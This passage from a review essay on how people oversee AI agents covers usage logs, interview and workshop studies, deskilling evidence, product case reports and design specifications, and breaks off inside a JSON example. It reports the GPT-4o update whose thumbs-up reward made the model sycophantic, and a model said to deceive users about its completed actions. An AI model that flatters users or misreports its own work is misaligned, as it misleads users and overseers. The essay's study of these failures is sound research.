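| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Troubled sessions that ended in failure with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified successes 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though Anthropic suggests that managers may just be more likely to say so when they get what they want.

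People can direct a coding agent without being programmers, but they do much worse if they don't understand the problem they want it to solve. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough. Experts also got more work from each prompt, with a typical one leading to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice.

Part of this gap may come from how Claude measured expertise. It rated expertise and success from the same conversation, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore make its user look like a novice. Experts may also ask for more tests, which leaves more evidence of success. The gap in partial success doesn't depend on such evidence, but it could still arise if Claude underrated the expertise of users whose sessions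 went badly.

The study also can't show whether anyone went on to use the code, or whether it had faults the tests missed. A novice may be able to tell that a booking page works, but not that it exposes customers' addresses. Her session could count as a verified success even though nobody had checked the part most likely to do harm.

### How developers say they supervise agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them experienced programmers, in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

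The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. Some kept files of standing instructions or lists of things the agent must never delete, while others used the default settings. They also drafted plans with the agent and split large jobs into small ones they could test separately. One wrote the central piece of code himself when the agent couldn't interpret his request correctly. They discussed reviewing the finished work more than any other kind of oversight.

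How closely developers reviewed an agent's code depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration.

When the agent corrects an error, it may change other parts of the code too, so developers felt they had to review everything again. To save effort, they relied on four shortcuts:

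- They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the changes or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and was more confident in their answers when they agreed. This check helps only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

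Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody has time to check everything. That seems right for tests, provided a person has reviewed them. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is harder to defend, because the developer is least likely to notice a mistake there later.

### Do experienced users still watch?

The interviews conflict with Anthropic's interpretation of its logs. The company takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but the developers interviewed rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never sought out its reasoning.

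A log can record an interruption without showing whether the user had been watching. Some of the developers noticed trouble only because a run was taking unusually long or a conversation had gone on for too many turns. This fits Anthropic's finding that many interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user could interrupt for any of these reasons after ignoring the agent for half an hour.

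The interviews have weaknesses too. People may not remember or mention brief glances at a screen. These developers also mostly gave their agents small jobs that finished quickly, so they had little reason to watch. People who leave an agent running for an hour may behave differently. The interviews also took place before the period that most of the logs cover.

The logs and interviews agree more closely about what happens before the agent starts. In the logs, users make most of the planning decisions and reject many plans, and in the interviews, developers described putting a lot of effort into planning. Experienced users probably still oversee their agents, mainly by setting limits, shaping the plan and checking the result. Neither source shows how many mistakes they catch this way. Researchers could measure this by planting harmless errors in consenting developers' own projects and counting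 how many the developers find.

If people seldom watch an agent, a stop button may offer less protection than designers hope. Stopping the agent can also mean losing its work. One developer said that redirecting an agent midway didn't work, so she had to stop it, rewrite her request and start again. For longer jobs, planned pauses may suit people better. In a survey of 21 experienced users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

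### Experts who regrade instead of overseeing

Developers supervise agents to get their own work done, but for other people oversight is a separate duty, and they may not know how to do it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had experience of grading. Working in groups of three, they had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer.

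In all four groups, people began by marking the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the system's. They soon found this slow and frustrating. One person said the layout of the answers had drawn her back into her old grading habits. Later they tried checking only some answers, such as those with full marks or no marks, or those of students who had narrowly failed.

The groups then designed their own interfaces on paper. Two left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each mark, because such buttons would encourage people to go through every answer again. Both kept a single button for finishing the whole task. One of the two also separated finding errors from fixing them. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers so that people could choose where to look.

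This is nearly the opposite of an agent that asks for approval for each action. The paper designs would let a person spend her time on the doubtful cases, but any answer she didn't check would keep its mark. That is acceptable only if the system is usually right and the sorting brings its mistakes to her attention.

From the workshops and research on job satisfaction, the paper derives twelve considerations for designers:

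| Oversight work should be | Designers should consider |
|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety in the skills it requires; a meaningful contribution |
| Open to mastery | Understanding of the AI system; understanding of the overseer's role; feedback on progress and effects |
| Autonomous | Choice of when to work; choice of how to check and intervene |
| Social | Contact with other overseers; a connection to the people affected; the way the overseer relates to the AI system |
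| Tolerable | A manageable workload; a clear division of tasks between person and system |

The considerations can conflict. Some participants wanted the AI system to seem like a colleague, and one group drew it as a penguin that danced when a student gave a good answer. The paper warns that such designs could make overseers feel more connected but could also bias their judgement. It presents the twelve considerations as points to think about, not rules, and it didn't test whether any of the designs helped people find more errors.

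### Three months of overseeing a tutor

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) tried some of these ideas in a real job. They followed eight tutors on a university statistics course in which 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and comment on how it should have behaved. The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, gave them four questionnaires and held workshops after six and twelve weeks.

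By the sixth week, the tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that it made any difference. One said the time it took was spent "for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job was to help students. They had plenty of freedom, and the workload was manageable. In week nine, the researchers made six changes:

| Change | What the tutors made of it |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations | They valued the control and could pick more interesting ones |
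| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community |
| An inbox with comments on their feedback | They found it useful but wanted comments more often |
| New instructions for the assistant, based on their feedback | They wanted their feedback to keep changing it |
| A way to save conversations for later | They discussed it little; one used it to get advice from colleagues |
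| Messages to students | They could respond to specific problems, but students couldn't reply |

The changes made the work more interesting for some tutors and brought them into closer contact with one another. Seven of the eight also gave higher ratings for mastery, or how well they understood the task and its effects. But seven rated the work as equally social or less social than before, even though they liked the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page made them notice how little contact they had. The tutors used the new version for only about three weeks, at the busy end of term, so other things may have affected their answers.

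The tutors still couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect, and for most of the term the comments had none, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them change the assistant. To fix both problems, the course team would have had to act on the comments regularly and show the tutors the results, not just add a progress bar or a thank-you message.

The tutors also lacked a shared standard for how the assistant should behave. One noticed that he had criticised a behaviour in one conversation and its opposite in another. An interface can display a standard and show tutors where they disagree, but someone with authority over the course has to set that standard, for example by deciding how much of an answer a hint should give away. Otherwise, each tutor in effect sets the policy for the conversations she reads.

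The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. Overseers who enjoy their work may pay more attention, but a filter that lets them choose interesting conversations could lead them to skip dull ones that contain errors.

### A measured loss of skill

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people lose skills they no longer use. In the survey in *Hedwig*, 12 of 21 developers were concerned about losing their understanding of their own code. The best-measured case of skill loss after AI use comes from medicine.

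Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some clinics have an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the video. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The uncertainty range for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

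But the study had no comparison group, and other things changed at the same time. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the system arrived, from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have missed more adenomas. The patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the later period may also have been less likely to have adenomas.

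Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no clear loss. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. The figures show how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
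| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their rate afterwards was not significantly different from before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors hardly changed at any stage, but the uncertainty range for their before-and-after comparison includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the start, and five did better.

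Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear after doctors stop using the system. If so, it would matter most where doctors switch between working with and without AI, or where the system sometimes fails.

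The doctors in the colonoscopy studies still searched for growths themselves, with AI pointing out places to look. Someone who hands a whole task to an agent gets less practice and so might lose more skill, but these studies can't show how much. A similar study could test how well programmers find bugs by hand before they start using agents, while they use agents for other work, and after a few weeks without them.

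## Case reports: what product teams chose and what went wrong

Product teams sometimes describe the designs they tried and dropped, which don't appear in usage logs of the finished product. Companies and journalists sometimes explain how a feature failed. Each account covers a single product, and a company writing about its own product decides what to leave out.

### Bots in place of chats

xAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) is an unusually detailed account of this kind. Grok Bot lets people hand continuing work to agents called Bots. Most AI products list past conversations down the side of the screen. The design team thought this suited one-off questions, since people rarely return to anything older than their last five chats, but not an agent that should remember earlier work. Grok Bot's sidebar therefore lists Bots. Each has a name, a picture, a job title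 and its own memory, and a line of news appears under the name. In the company's example, one Bot has drafted eight introductions and is holding them until the user sends them.

The team also reduced the number of terms users have to learn. Users of AI products encounter terms like models, context windows, system prompts, connectors and sandboxes. Grok Bot users need to learn five: Bots, chats, prompts, tools and artifacts. Artifacts are the documents, code and other lasting things that Bots make. A user can save a prompt as a routine, which runs on a schedule or after an event such as a new message.

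Hiding how a product works makes it easier to start using, but can also mislead people. The design account states that each Bot has its own computer. According to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, a help page last updated in November, all of a user's Bots share one cloud computer, including its files, browser sessions and command-line credentials. The company warns users not to rely on separate Bots for security. The product may have changed after September, or the design account may describe only how the product looks. In either case, a user who sees a legal Bot and a finance Bot with different names, faces and memories could easily assume that one can't open the other's files.

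Removing a Bot can mislead people in a similar way. xAI's *Create and manage Bots* explains that a hidden Bot keeps running its routines, and that deleting a Bot can leave its files and sign-ins on the shared computer.

### What an avatar can show

The team used each Bot's avatar, a simple shape with expressive eyes, to show whether the Bot is idle, thinking, working, waiting, blocked or done. It first considered the usual three animated dots, but users would have struggled to tell a working Bot from a stuck one. It then tried a short description of the current step, but once people could see one step, they wanted to see the rest. In xAI's user research, people wanted the steps mostly as a sign that the Bot hadn't stalled or gone off track. The team settled on an avatar that moves while the Bot is active and shows the current action when the user hovers over it.

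An avatar's movement shows that a Bot is working, but not whether it is doing the right thing. If the consultant's Bot is moving the wrong Friday meeting, its avatar looks just as busy as if it had picked the right one. A "blocked" state helps only when the software detects a problem. The hover text could reveal the mistake, but she has to suspect something before she checks, and the movement gives her a reason to think the work is going well.

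### Where to put the Bot's computer

A Bot uses its computer to browse the web, edit files and run software. The team explored four ways to show that computer to the user:

| Layout | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Floating window | Easy to reach, but covered the conversation |
| Side by side | Kept the work in view and encouraged people to watch it |
| Pop-up that takes over the screen until closed | Easy to check, but made the Bot's workspace feel like an interruption |
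| Full screen | Plenty of room, but pushed the conversation out of sight |

The more prominent the computer was, the more the product encouraged people to supervise it. The team treated this as a reason to make the computer less prominent. A company that wanted more oversight could use the same finding to justify the side-by-side view. The account doesn't report how many people were involved, how the team measured supervision, or whether those who watched more caught more mistakes. The finding is plausible, since people tend to look at things that move beside their work, but the size of the effect is unknown.

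The final design has three levels: status, preview and takeover. An icon in the title bar turns purple while the computer is active. Clicking it opens a preview in a side panel, where the user can follow the work without leaving the conversation. To take over, the user opens the computer full screen, controls it and then hands it back. The team compares this to glancing at a coworker's screen and sitting down to help when asked.

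The help page's examples of takeover include completing a single sign-on, passing a test for robots and confirming a card with a bank. A user needs little context to type a code from her phone, so takeover in cases like these needn't recreate the problem Bainbridge described, in which an operator who hasn't been following the process suddenly has to run it. She would need a lot more context if the Bot got stuck halfway through a tax return.

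### Should the interface ask less of people?

The team removed window controls, computer-view options and technical details about the agents. It considered but rejected dashboards, assignment boards and explicit handoff controls for groups of Bots because each gave the user more to coordinate. Some users had already made a "Chief of Staff" Bot to direct the others, so the team let coordinating Bots handle routine work and consult the user on matters of judgement. The team concluded that an interface should require less of the user as agents take on more responsibility.

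Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued that people who oversee agents need much more support than they get. Like xAI, they want agents to handle routine decisions freely within limits and save people's attention for important choices. But xAI treats watching the agent mostly as effort that the product should spare people, while Mitchell and colleagues think a person who stops following the work gradually becomes less able to judge it.

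The earlier experiments partly support each side. People using Magentic-UI had a live view of the agent's browser and still missed many of its errors, so showing the agent's computer may take up users' attention without protecting them. But one user noticed the agent's assumption about where the aquarium visitors lived only because she happened to be watching. She would probably have missed it if the browser had been hidden behind a purple icon.

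虎嗅网 takes a position in between, arguing that stronger AI doesn't necessarily mean less interface. How much people see should depend on how risky, reversible, uncertain and long the task is. A short, safe task could run invisibly. For a slightly riskier one, the agent could act and then inform the user. Before a payment or an outside message, it could prepare everything and wait for approval. Uncertain, creative work would get a shared workspace. This is an essayist's untested proposal, and it depends on somebody rating the risk correctly in advance, when the aquarium task would have looked safe.

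An experiment could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers would randomly assign people to use the same Bot with either the side-by-side view or the three levels for several months of their own work. With the participants' consent, they would plant harmless errors, some visible in the finished result and others only in the process. They would count the errors people caught in time, the good work people interrupted and the hours they spent supervising. They would also test how well people could take over a half-finished task.

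Which design is better could still depend on the job. Suppose a Bot makes four mistakes a month. With the computer always in view, its user catches two and spends ten hours watching. With the three levels, she catches one and spends an hour. The visible computer then prevents one more mistake but takes nine more hours of her time. That is worth it if the mistake would have lost her a client, but not if it would have put a receipt in the wrong folder. If she caught two with either design, xAI's three levels would be better.

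### What Grok Bot does without asking

Grok Bot can ask people for fewer approvals partly because an automatic reviewer, Auto Review, checks its actions. Auto Review is on by default, and xAI says most actions run without a question to the user. When Auto Review refers an action to the user, an approval card shows the proposed action and its details, sometimes with a warning that it can't be undone. In the design account's example, the card for an email shows the sender, recipient, subject and full text above the buttons for sending or discarding it. This is much better than a bare "Send email to client?", which would have left the consultant guessing at those details.

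Other choices depend on how the work began. If the user asks for an email in chat, the Bot sends it from its own address once Auto Review allows it. If a routine produces the email, the Bot keeps it as a draft until she presses "send". This fits Horvitz's rule, since a direct request is strong evidence that she wants the email. Forwarded emails always wait for her.

If the user doesn't answer, a card from a chat stays open, while one from background work expires after 30 minutes and the Bot doesn't take the action. Not acting is the safer default for an email, but a user who spends the morning in meetings could come back to a routine that stopped at 8:05.

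A few of the shortcuts give the Bot lasting permission to act. Pressing "always allow" on an approval card saves a rule that lets similar actions run in future unless Auto Review stops them for another reason, so one careless click by a tired user can approve many actions. A payment card saved in the product's vault fills in at checkout without a separate approval each time, so users who want to approve every payment have to avoid saving their card.

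Auto Review also leaves some actions unchecked, including memory writes and most settings changes, according to xAI. Bots choose what to remember without asking, and not every saved memory appears in the chat. Personal Bots have no memory screen, so the user has to ask the Bot what it remembers. If the Bot leaves something out, the user has no list to check its answer against.

According to xAI's *Grok Bot security*, only the Enterprise plan lets administrators record Bots' actions or force everyone to keep Auto Review on. A small firm on the ordinary team plan can have the same Bots email its clients without either safeguard.

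### Dots and Muse

OpenAI and Meta released always-on agents in the same month. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, gives examples of work a dot might start by itself. A dot could notice that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal. It could also see that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check whether the shop matches lower prices, and start a refund request once the user approves.

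Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that people message in its own app or in WhatsApp. Muse keeps working after they close the app and uses what it remembers about them to make suggestions. For example, it might turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list and recall a friend's allergies before sending dinner invitations.

| | Grok Bot | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
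| Starts without a new request | Routines the user has set up; check-ins from a "primary" Bot | Looks for ways to help, such as a price drop on a past purchase | Suggestions from memory; further work on a goal |
| Asks first | When Auto Review or the user's own rule calls for it; emails from background work | Before sensitive actions, such as starting a refund request | Before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or buying something |
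| Ways to stop it | Deny an action, take over the computer, pause a routine | Pause the dot | Change or remove its access to a service |

A routine on a timer isn't proactive by Tang and colleagues' definition, but a dot that discovers the cheaper television is. The dot has chosen the subject as well as the moment. Nobody asked it to watch television prices, so nobody set limits on what it should do about them. In this example, the dot does only harmless research until the user approves the request. That is close to "assisting," which Tang and colleagues place between asking and acting.

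Both companies also put a separate check in front of the agent. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists one among the product's protections, along with custom user-written rules. Muse has a second agent called Sentinel, which runs separately on the same virtual machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta executives cite the risk that users will approve requests reflexively. Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions and lets less risky tasks that are already authorised go ahead. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period, so they can let Muse read their mail but not send any.

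These protections differ more when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users can pause a dot at any time, which helps someone who doesn't yet know what the problem is. Removing Muse's access to email is more precise, but it helps only if the user knows that email is the problem. Neither control can recall a message that has already been sent.

A person also has to find out that something went wrong. Someone who checks an agent's work for a few minutes a day depends heavily on its reports, which may be wrong. Meta promises a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do, which protects the user best if the surrounding system writes it instead of the agent. According to the news report *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), OpenAI announced the day before it launched Dots that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1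 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Dots launched on the older GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned.

The same article describes a trial by the journalist Casey Newton, whose dot declined a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions. Newton was impressed. His trial shows that a dot can do this work for one person in limited testing, but it provides little evidence of how reliably a dot would handle invitations over long use, or whether it would recognize one he would have rearranged his day to accept.

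Business interests can conflict with some of these controls. Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, which gives the company a reason to make purchases easy to approve. Since 18 November, OpenAI has turned Dots on by default for eligible Enterprise workspaces unless an administrator opts out, so some employees will have a standing agent available because nobody at their company made a decision about it.

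### A checkbox that made conversations searchable

In the summer of 2025, people found private-looking ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. ChatGPT let users create a link to share a conversation. The window for creating the link had a checkbox for making the chat "discoverable", with smaller text explaining that it could then appear in web searches.

On 31 July, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, announced on X that the company was removing the option, which he called a short-lived experiment to help people find useful conversations. Chats had become searchable only if users selected them and ticked the box, but Stuckey acknowledged that the feature gave people too many chances to share things they didn't intend to. OpenAI began working with search engines to remove the results.

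The checkbox recorded a choice without ensuring that the person understood it. Someone sending holiday plans to her sister might reasonably think that a link has to be "discoverable" for her sister to open it. The same small window also covered sharing with two very different audiences. A link reaches the people she sends it to and anyone they pass it on to, while a search result can reach her employer. Unticking the box later wouldn't immediately remove a copy that a search engine had already stored.

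Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the search results how often people made this mistake. *Fast Company* found almost 4,500 shared conversations through Google, and *404 Media* reported a few days later that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000. Some users surely meant to make their conversations public. To work out an error rate, OpenAI would need to know how many people saw the checkbox, how many ticked it and how many of those misunderstood it.

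### Meta's public feed

The Meta AI app, released in April 2025, had a "Discover" feed where people could publish their conversations with the chatbot. Meta stressed at the launch that nothing would appear there unless the user chose to post it. To post a conversation, a user pressed a share button, saw a preview and then pressed a second button. By June, journalists were finding posts about medical problems, legal trouble and other private matters, some with names and home addresses.

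Many of these people apparently didn't realise that strangers would see what they posted. The extra screen gave them another chance to stop, but a preview of a conversation looks much like the conversation itself. After the press reports, Meta added a warning that posts are public and that people should avoid sharing sensitive information.

The warning is a sensible fix, but we can't tell from this case whether it would have prevented the original mistakes. Comparing the number of accidental posts before and after the warning wouldn't be enough, because news coverage in the same week may have taught people about the feed. Meta could have tested the warning by showing it to a random half of users and asking everyone, just after they posted, who they thought could see their post. The same test could have compared the warning with a button labelled "publish to everyone", or with a version of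 the app that had no feed.

### How a thumbs-up can change a model

ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below each answer. OpenAI can use these ratings in training, although the buttons look like a way to comment on a single answer. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published a longer explanation on 2 May.

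In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

A simple example shows how this can change a model's character. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job to sell handmade candles. One answer points out that the plan doesn't cover her rent, and the other calls the plan brave and inspired. The scores here are invented:

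| Answer | Main reward | Predicted thumbs-up reward |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If w is the weight on the thumbs-up signal, the total reward for each answer is

R = (1 − w) · main reward + w · thumbs-up reward

The flattering answer scores higher whenever the weight w is above one third. At a weight of 0.3, the candid answer scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69, so training makes candour slightly more likely. At 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.72 and the candid one 0.68, so training makes flattery more likely. Over many prompts, that small difference can become a general habit of agreeing with people, which affects every user of the model, including those who have never pressed the buttons.

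The buttons are part of the cause. A person presses a button seconds after reading the answer, when she knows whether it pleased her but not whether the advice was good. She may need six months of candle sales to find that out. A thumbs-up also doesn't show whether she found the answer correct, kind, quick or simply what she had hoped to hear.

OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release. The new model did well on standard evaluations, and people seemed to like it in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the positive results from users. Those results had much the same weakness as the thumbs-up data, because if people like flattery in the moment, a flattering model will do well in a trial that measures what they like.

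The buttons may not have been solely responsible, because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. To measure the buttons' effect, the company would have to train the same model with and without the button feedback and compare the results.

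Even so, this is the closest real case to the training loop that Mitchell and colleagues predict for agents, in which approvals from tired users teach a model to produce work that is easy to approve. The people who used ChatGPT's feedback buttons were rating conversation rather than overseeing actions, so the case supports only the general mechanism. A designer could weaken that mechanism by asking separately whether an answer was pleasant and whether it was correct, or by asking again after the user has acted on it. Fewer people would probably answer the later question, but they would be judging the advice itself. OpenAI instead promised to treat problems such as sycophancy as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

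## Specifications: design guidelines, behaviour documents and protocols

Companies use three kinds of document to specify how people and AI systems should interact. Design guidelines advise the people who build a product. Behaviour documents set out how a model should act, and its developer uses them in training. Protocols define the messages that programs exchange, for example when an agent shows someone a form. All three are voluntary, unlike the duties that some laws impose.

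### The 18 guidelines of 2019

In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Amershi, Weld and colleagues set out to replace two decades of scattered advice with one list. The Microsoft team collected 168 recommendations, grouped them into 35 concepts and cut those to 20 guidelines. After trying the 20 on real products, they kept 18. Several of the guidelines closely resemble the principles that Eric Horvitz, a co-author, published in 1999.

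| Stage | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| First use | 1. Make clear what it can do. 2. Make clear how well it can do it. |
| During use | 3. Time its services to the context. 4. Show relevant information. 5. Match social norms. 6. Mitigate social biases. |
| When it is wrong | 7. Be easy to call on. 8. Be easy to dismiss. 9. Be easy to correct. 10. Do less when in doubt. 11. Make clear why it did what it did. |
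| Over time | 12. Remember recent interactions. 13. Learn from the user's behaviour. 14. Adapt cautiously. 15. Encourage detailed feedback. 16. Convey the consequences of the user's actions. 17. Provide global controls. 18. Notify users about changes. |

In the main test, 49 design practitioners searched 20 popular products, such as music services, navigation apps and voice assistants, for examples of each guideline being followed or broken. The results suggested that the guidelines were relevant to a wide range of products, and the team reworded some guidelines that had caused confusion.

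This is good evidence that designers can understand the list and use it to criticise a product. But the practitioners were inspecting the products, so the test can't show whether people make fewer mistakes with a product that follows the guidelines. To find that out, researchers would have to build two versions of a product, one that follows a guideline and one that breaks it, and compare how well people do with each.

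The experiments on displayed confidence and explanations come close to such a test for two of the guidelines. Confidence labels, an obvious way to follow guideline 2, made little difference. Explanations, an obvious way to follow guideline 11, reduced overreliance in some forms but not in others. A team could therefore follow guideline 11 and still choose a form of explanation that doesn't reduce overreliance.

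### What the list omits

The guidelines suit most of the products in the test well, since these recommended, predicted or answered something, but they are less complete for systems that act. Guideline 16 covers the consequences of the user's actions, such as how skipping a song will change later recommendations. The user of an agent also needs to know the consequences of the agent's actions, preferably beforehand. Guideline 8 helps users dismiss an unwanted suggestion, but they can't dismiss an email the agent has already sent.

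None of the guidelines covers asking permission before an irreversible step, limiting what an agent may spend, or handing over a half-finished task. The "Global controls" guideline could cover a stop button but doesn't require one. The list also has little for overseers other than the user, such as an auditor who needs a record of what happened.

A few guidelines need limits when a designer applies them to agents. Guideline 13, on learning from behaviour, is useful in a music service, where a bad guess wastes three minutes of someone's time. In an agent with a saved payment card, Tang and colleagues' rule that past acceptance doesn't count as permission would have to override it.

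The list also largely assumes that people know what they want from the system. Guideline 1 addresses the capability gap that Subramonyam and colleagues describe, but nothing in the list helps a person who hasn't yet decided what a good result looks like.

Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a page for product teams, still presents the 18 guidelines, with a workbook for choosing which ones to apply and a library of examples. Google has newer guidance specifically for people who want to offer their website's functions to agents (Chrome for Developers, 2026). It recommends marking functions that only read data, functions that return text from untrusted sources, and functions with significant or irreversible effects, such as booking travel. The agent or browser can then ask for confirmation before running the last kind. The guidance also suggests keeping each function's description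 under 500 characters.

Agents, not people, read those descriptions, so this guidance covers a part of the interface that never appears on a screen. It is preliminary and includes no test of whether the markings prevent mistakes. The markings also depend on the judgement of the site's developer. A calendar's developer might see moving a meeting as a trivial edit, but the consultant would not, because the change will send a notification to six guests.

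### Rules that the model carries out

A designer who wants a system to do less when it is uncertain has to build a mechanism for that. With a language model, the developer can also write the rule in plain language and train the model to follow it.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is asked to clean up a user's desktop and deletes all the files. To avoid this, the model should work out which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. Under the same version, the model should also stay within an agreed scope of autonomy, which can include points where it has to pause for approval.

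OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules and asks models to follow a chain of command that runs from the company through developers to users. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, asking clarifying questions and expressing uncertainty are guidelines, the lowest rank of rule, which context alone can override. A company that builds a product on the model can therefore switch off most clarifying questions with an instruction such as "complete the task without asking the user anything". The user may never see that instruction, although it affects her as much as any menu setting.

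Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on reasons than on ranked rules, but much of its advice about agents is similar. Claude should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for a person wastes time, it should look for a way to ask while it keeps working, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. Pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. Claude should preferably raise doubts about a task before starting, because a half-finished job can do more harm than one it never began. It should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and it should not undermine people's ability to stop or correct it.

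These are interface rules, even though no designer draws anything. When the consultant's agent asks which of Friday's two meetings to move, its question works like a dialogue box with two buttons, except that it appears only because the model produced it.

A trained rule can cover cases that nobody listed in advance. No programmer can write a condition that detects every vague request, but a model can often recognise that "clean up" is vague. A trained rule is less reliable than a programmed prompt, which appears every time its condition is met. A model that has learned to ask will sometimes fail to ask. It may also ask at the wrong moment, and Anthropic's usage logs can't show how often Claude Code does this.

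### Three protocols

To show someone a form, an agent could write the code for it, as the Google and Stanford systems for generating screens do. But running code written by a model is risky, especially when the agent belongs to another company. Google's *Introducing A2UI* describes an alternative in which the agent sends only a description of the screen. The app that the person is using then draws the screen from a catalog of trusted components, such as cards, buttons and text fields. The agent can use only the components in the catalog.

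MCP Apps lets a service supply its own interface. It extends the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI programs to outside tools and data. When an agent uses a tool, the tool can return an interactive page, which the AI program shows inside the conversation. Maintainers at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the proposal with the creators of MCP-UI, an earlier project. By January 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Goose and Visual Studio Code supported MCP Apps, according to the project (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

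With WebMCP, a website offers its functions to an agent in the user's browser, so the agent doesn't have to work out which button to click. In an example from Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP and AI agents*, a site offers a function called "bookSlot", and the agent fills in a date, time, name and email address. The draft specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, is not an official web standard.

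*The Web Is Growing a Second Interface* (Salkever, 2026) explains that WebMCP lets an agent operate a site, while MCP Apps lets a service show the person a screen. According to the A2UI project, an A2UI screen can also run inside an MCP App in hosts that support MCP Apps.

### A card for approving an email

Suppose the consultant's agent has drafted the email to her client and wants her approval. A2UI's *v1.0 Protocol Specification* (2025) allows the agent to send the whole card in one message:

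```json
{
  "version": "1.0",
  "createSurface": {
    "surfaceId": "email_card",
    "catalogId": "mail_app_catalog",
    "dataModel": {
      "draft": {
        "to": "client@example.com",
        "body": "Could we meet on Monday at two instead?"
      }
    },
    "components": [
      {"id": "root", "component": "Card", "child": "stack"},
      {"id": "stack", "component": "Column",
       "children": ["to", "body", "send", "discard"]},
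      {"id": "to", "component": "Text", "text": {"@path": "/draft/to"}},
      {"id": "body", "component": "TextField", "label": "Message",
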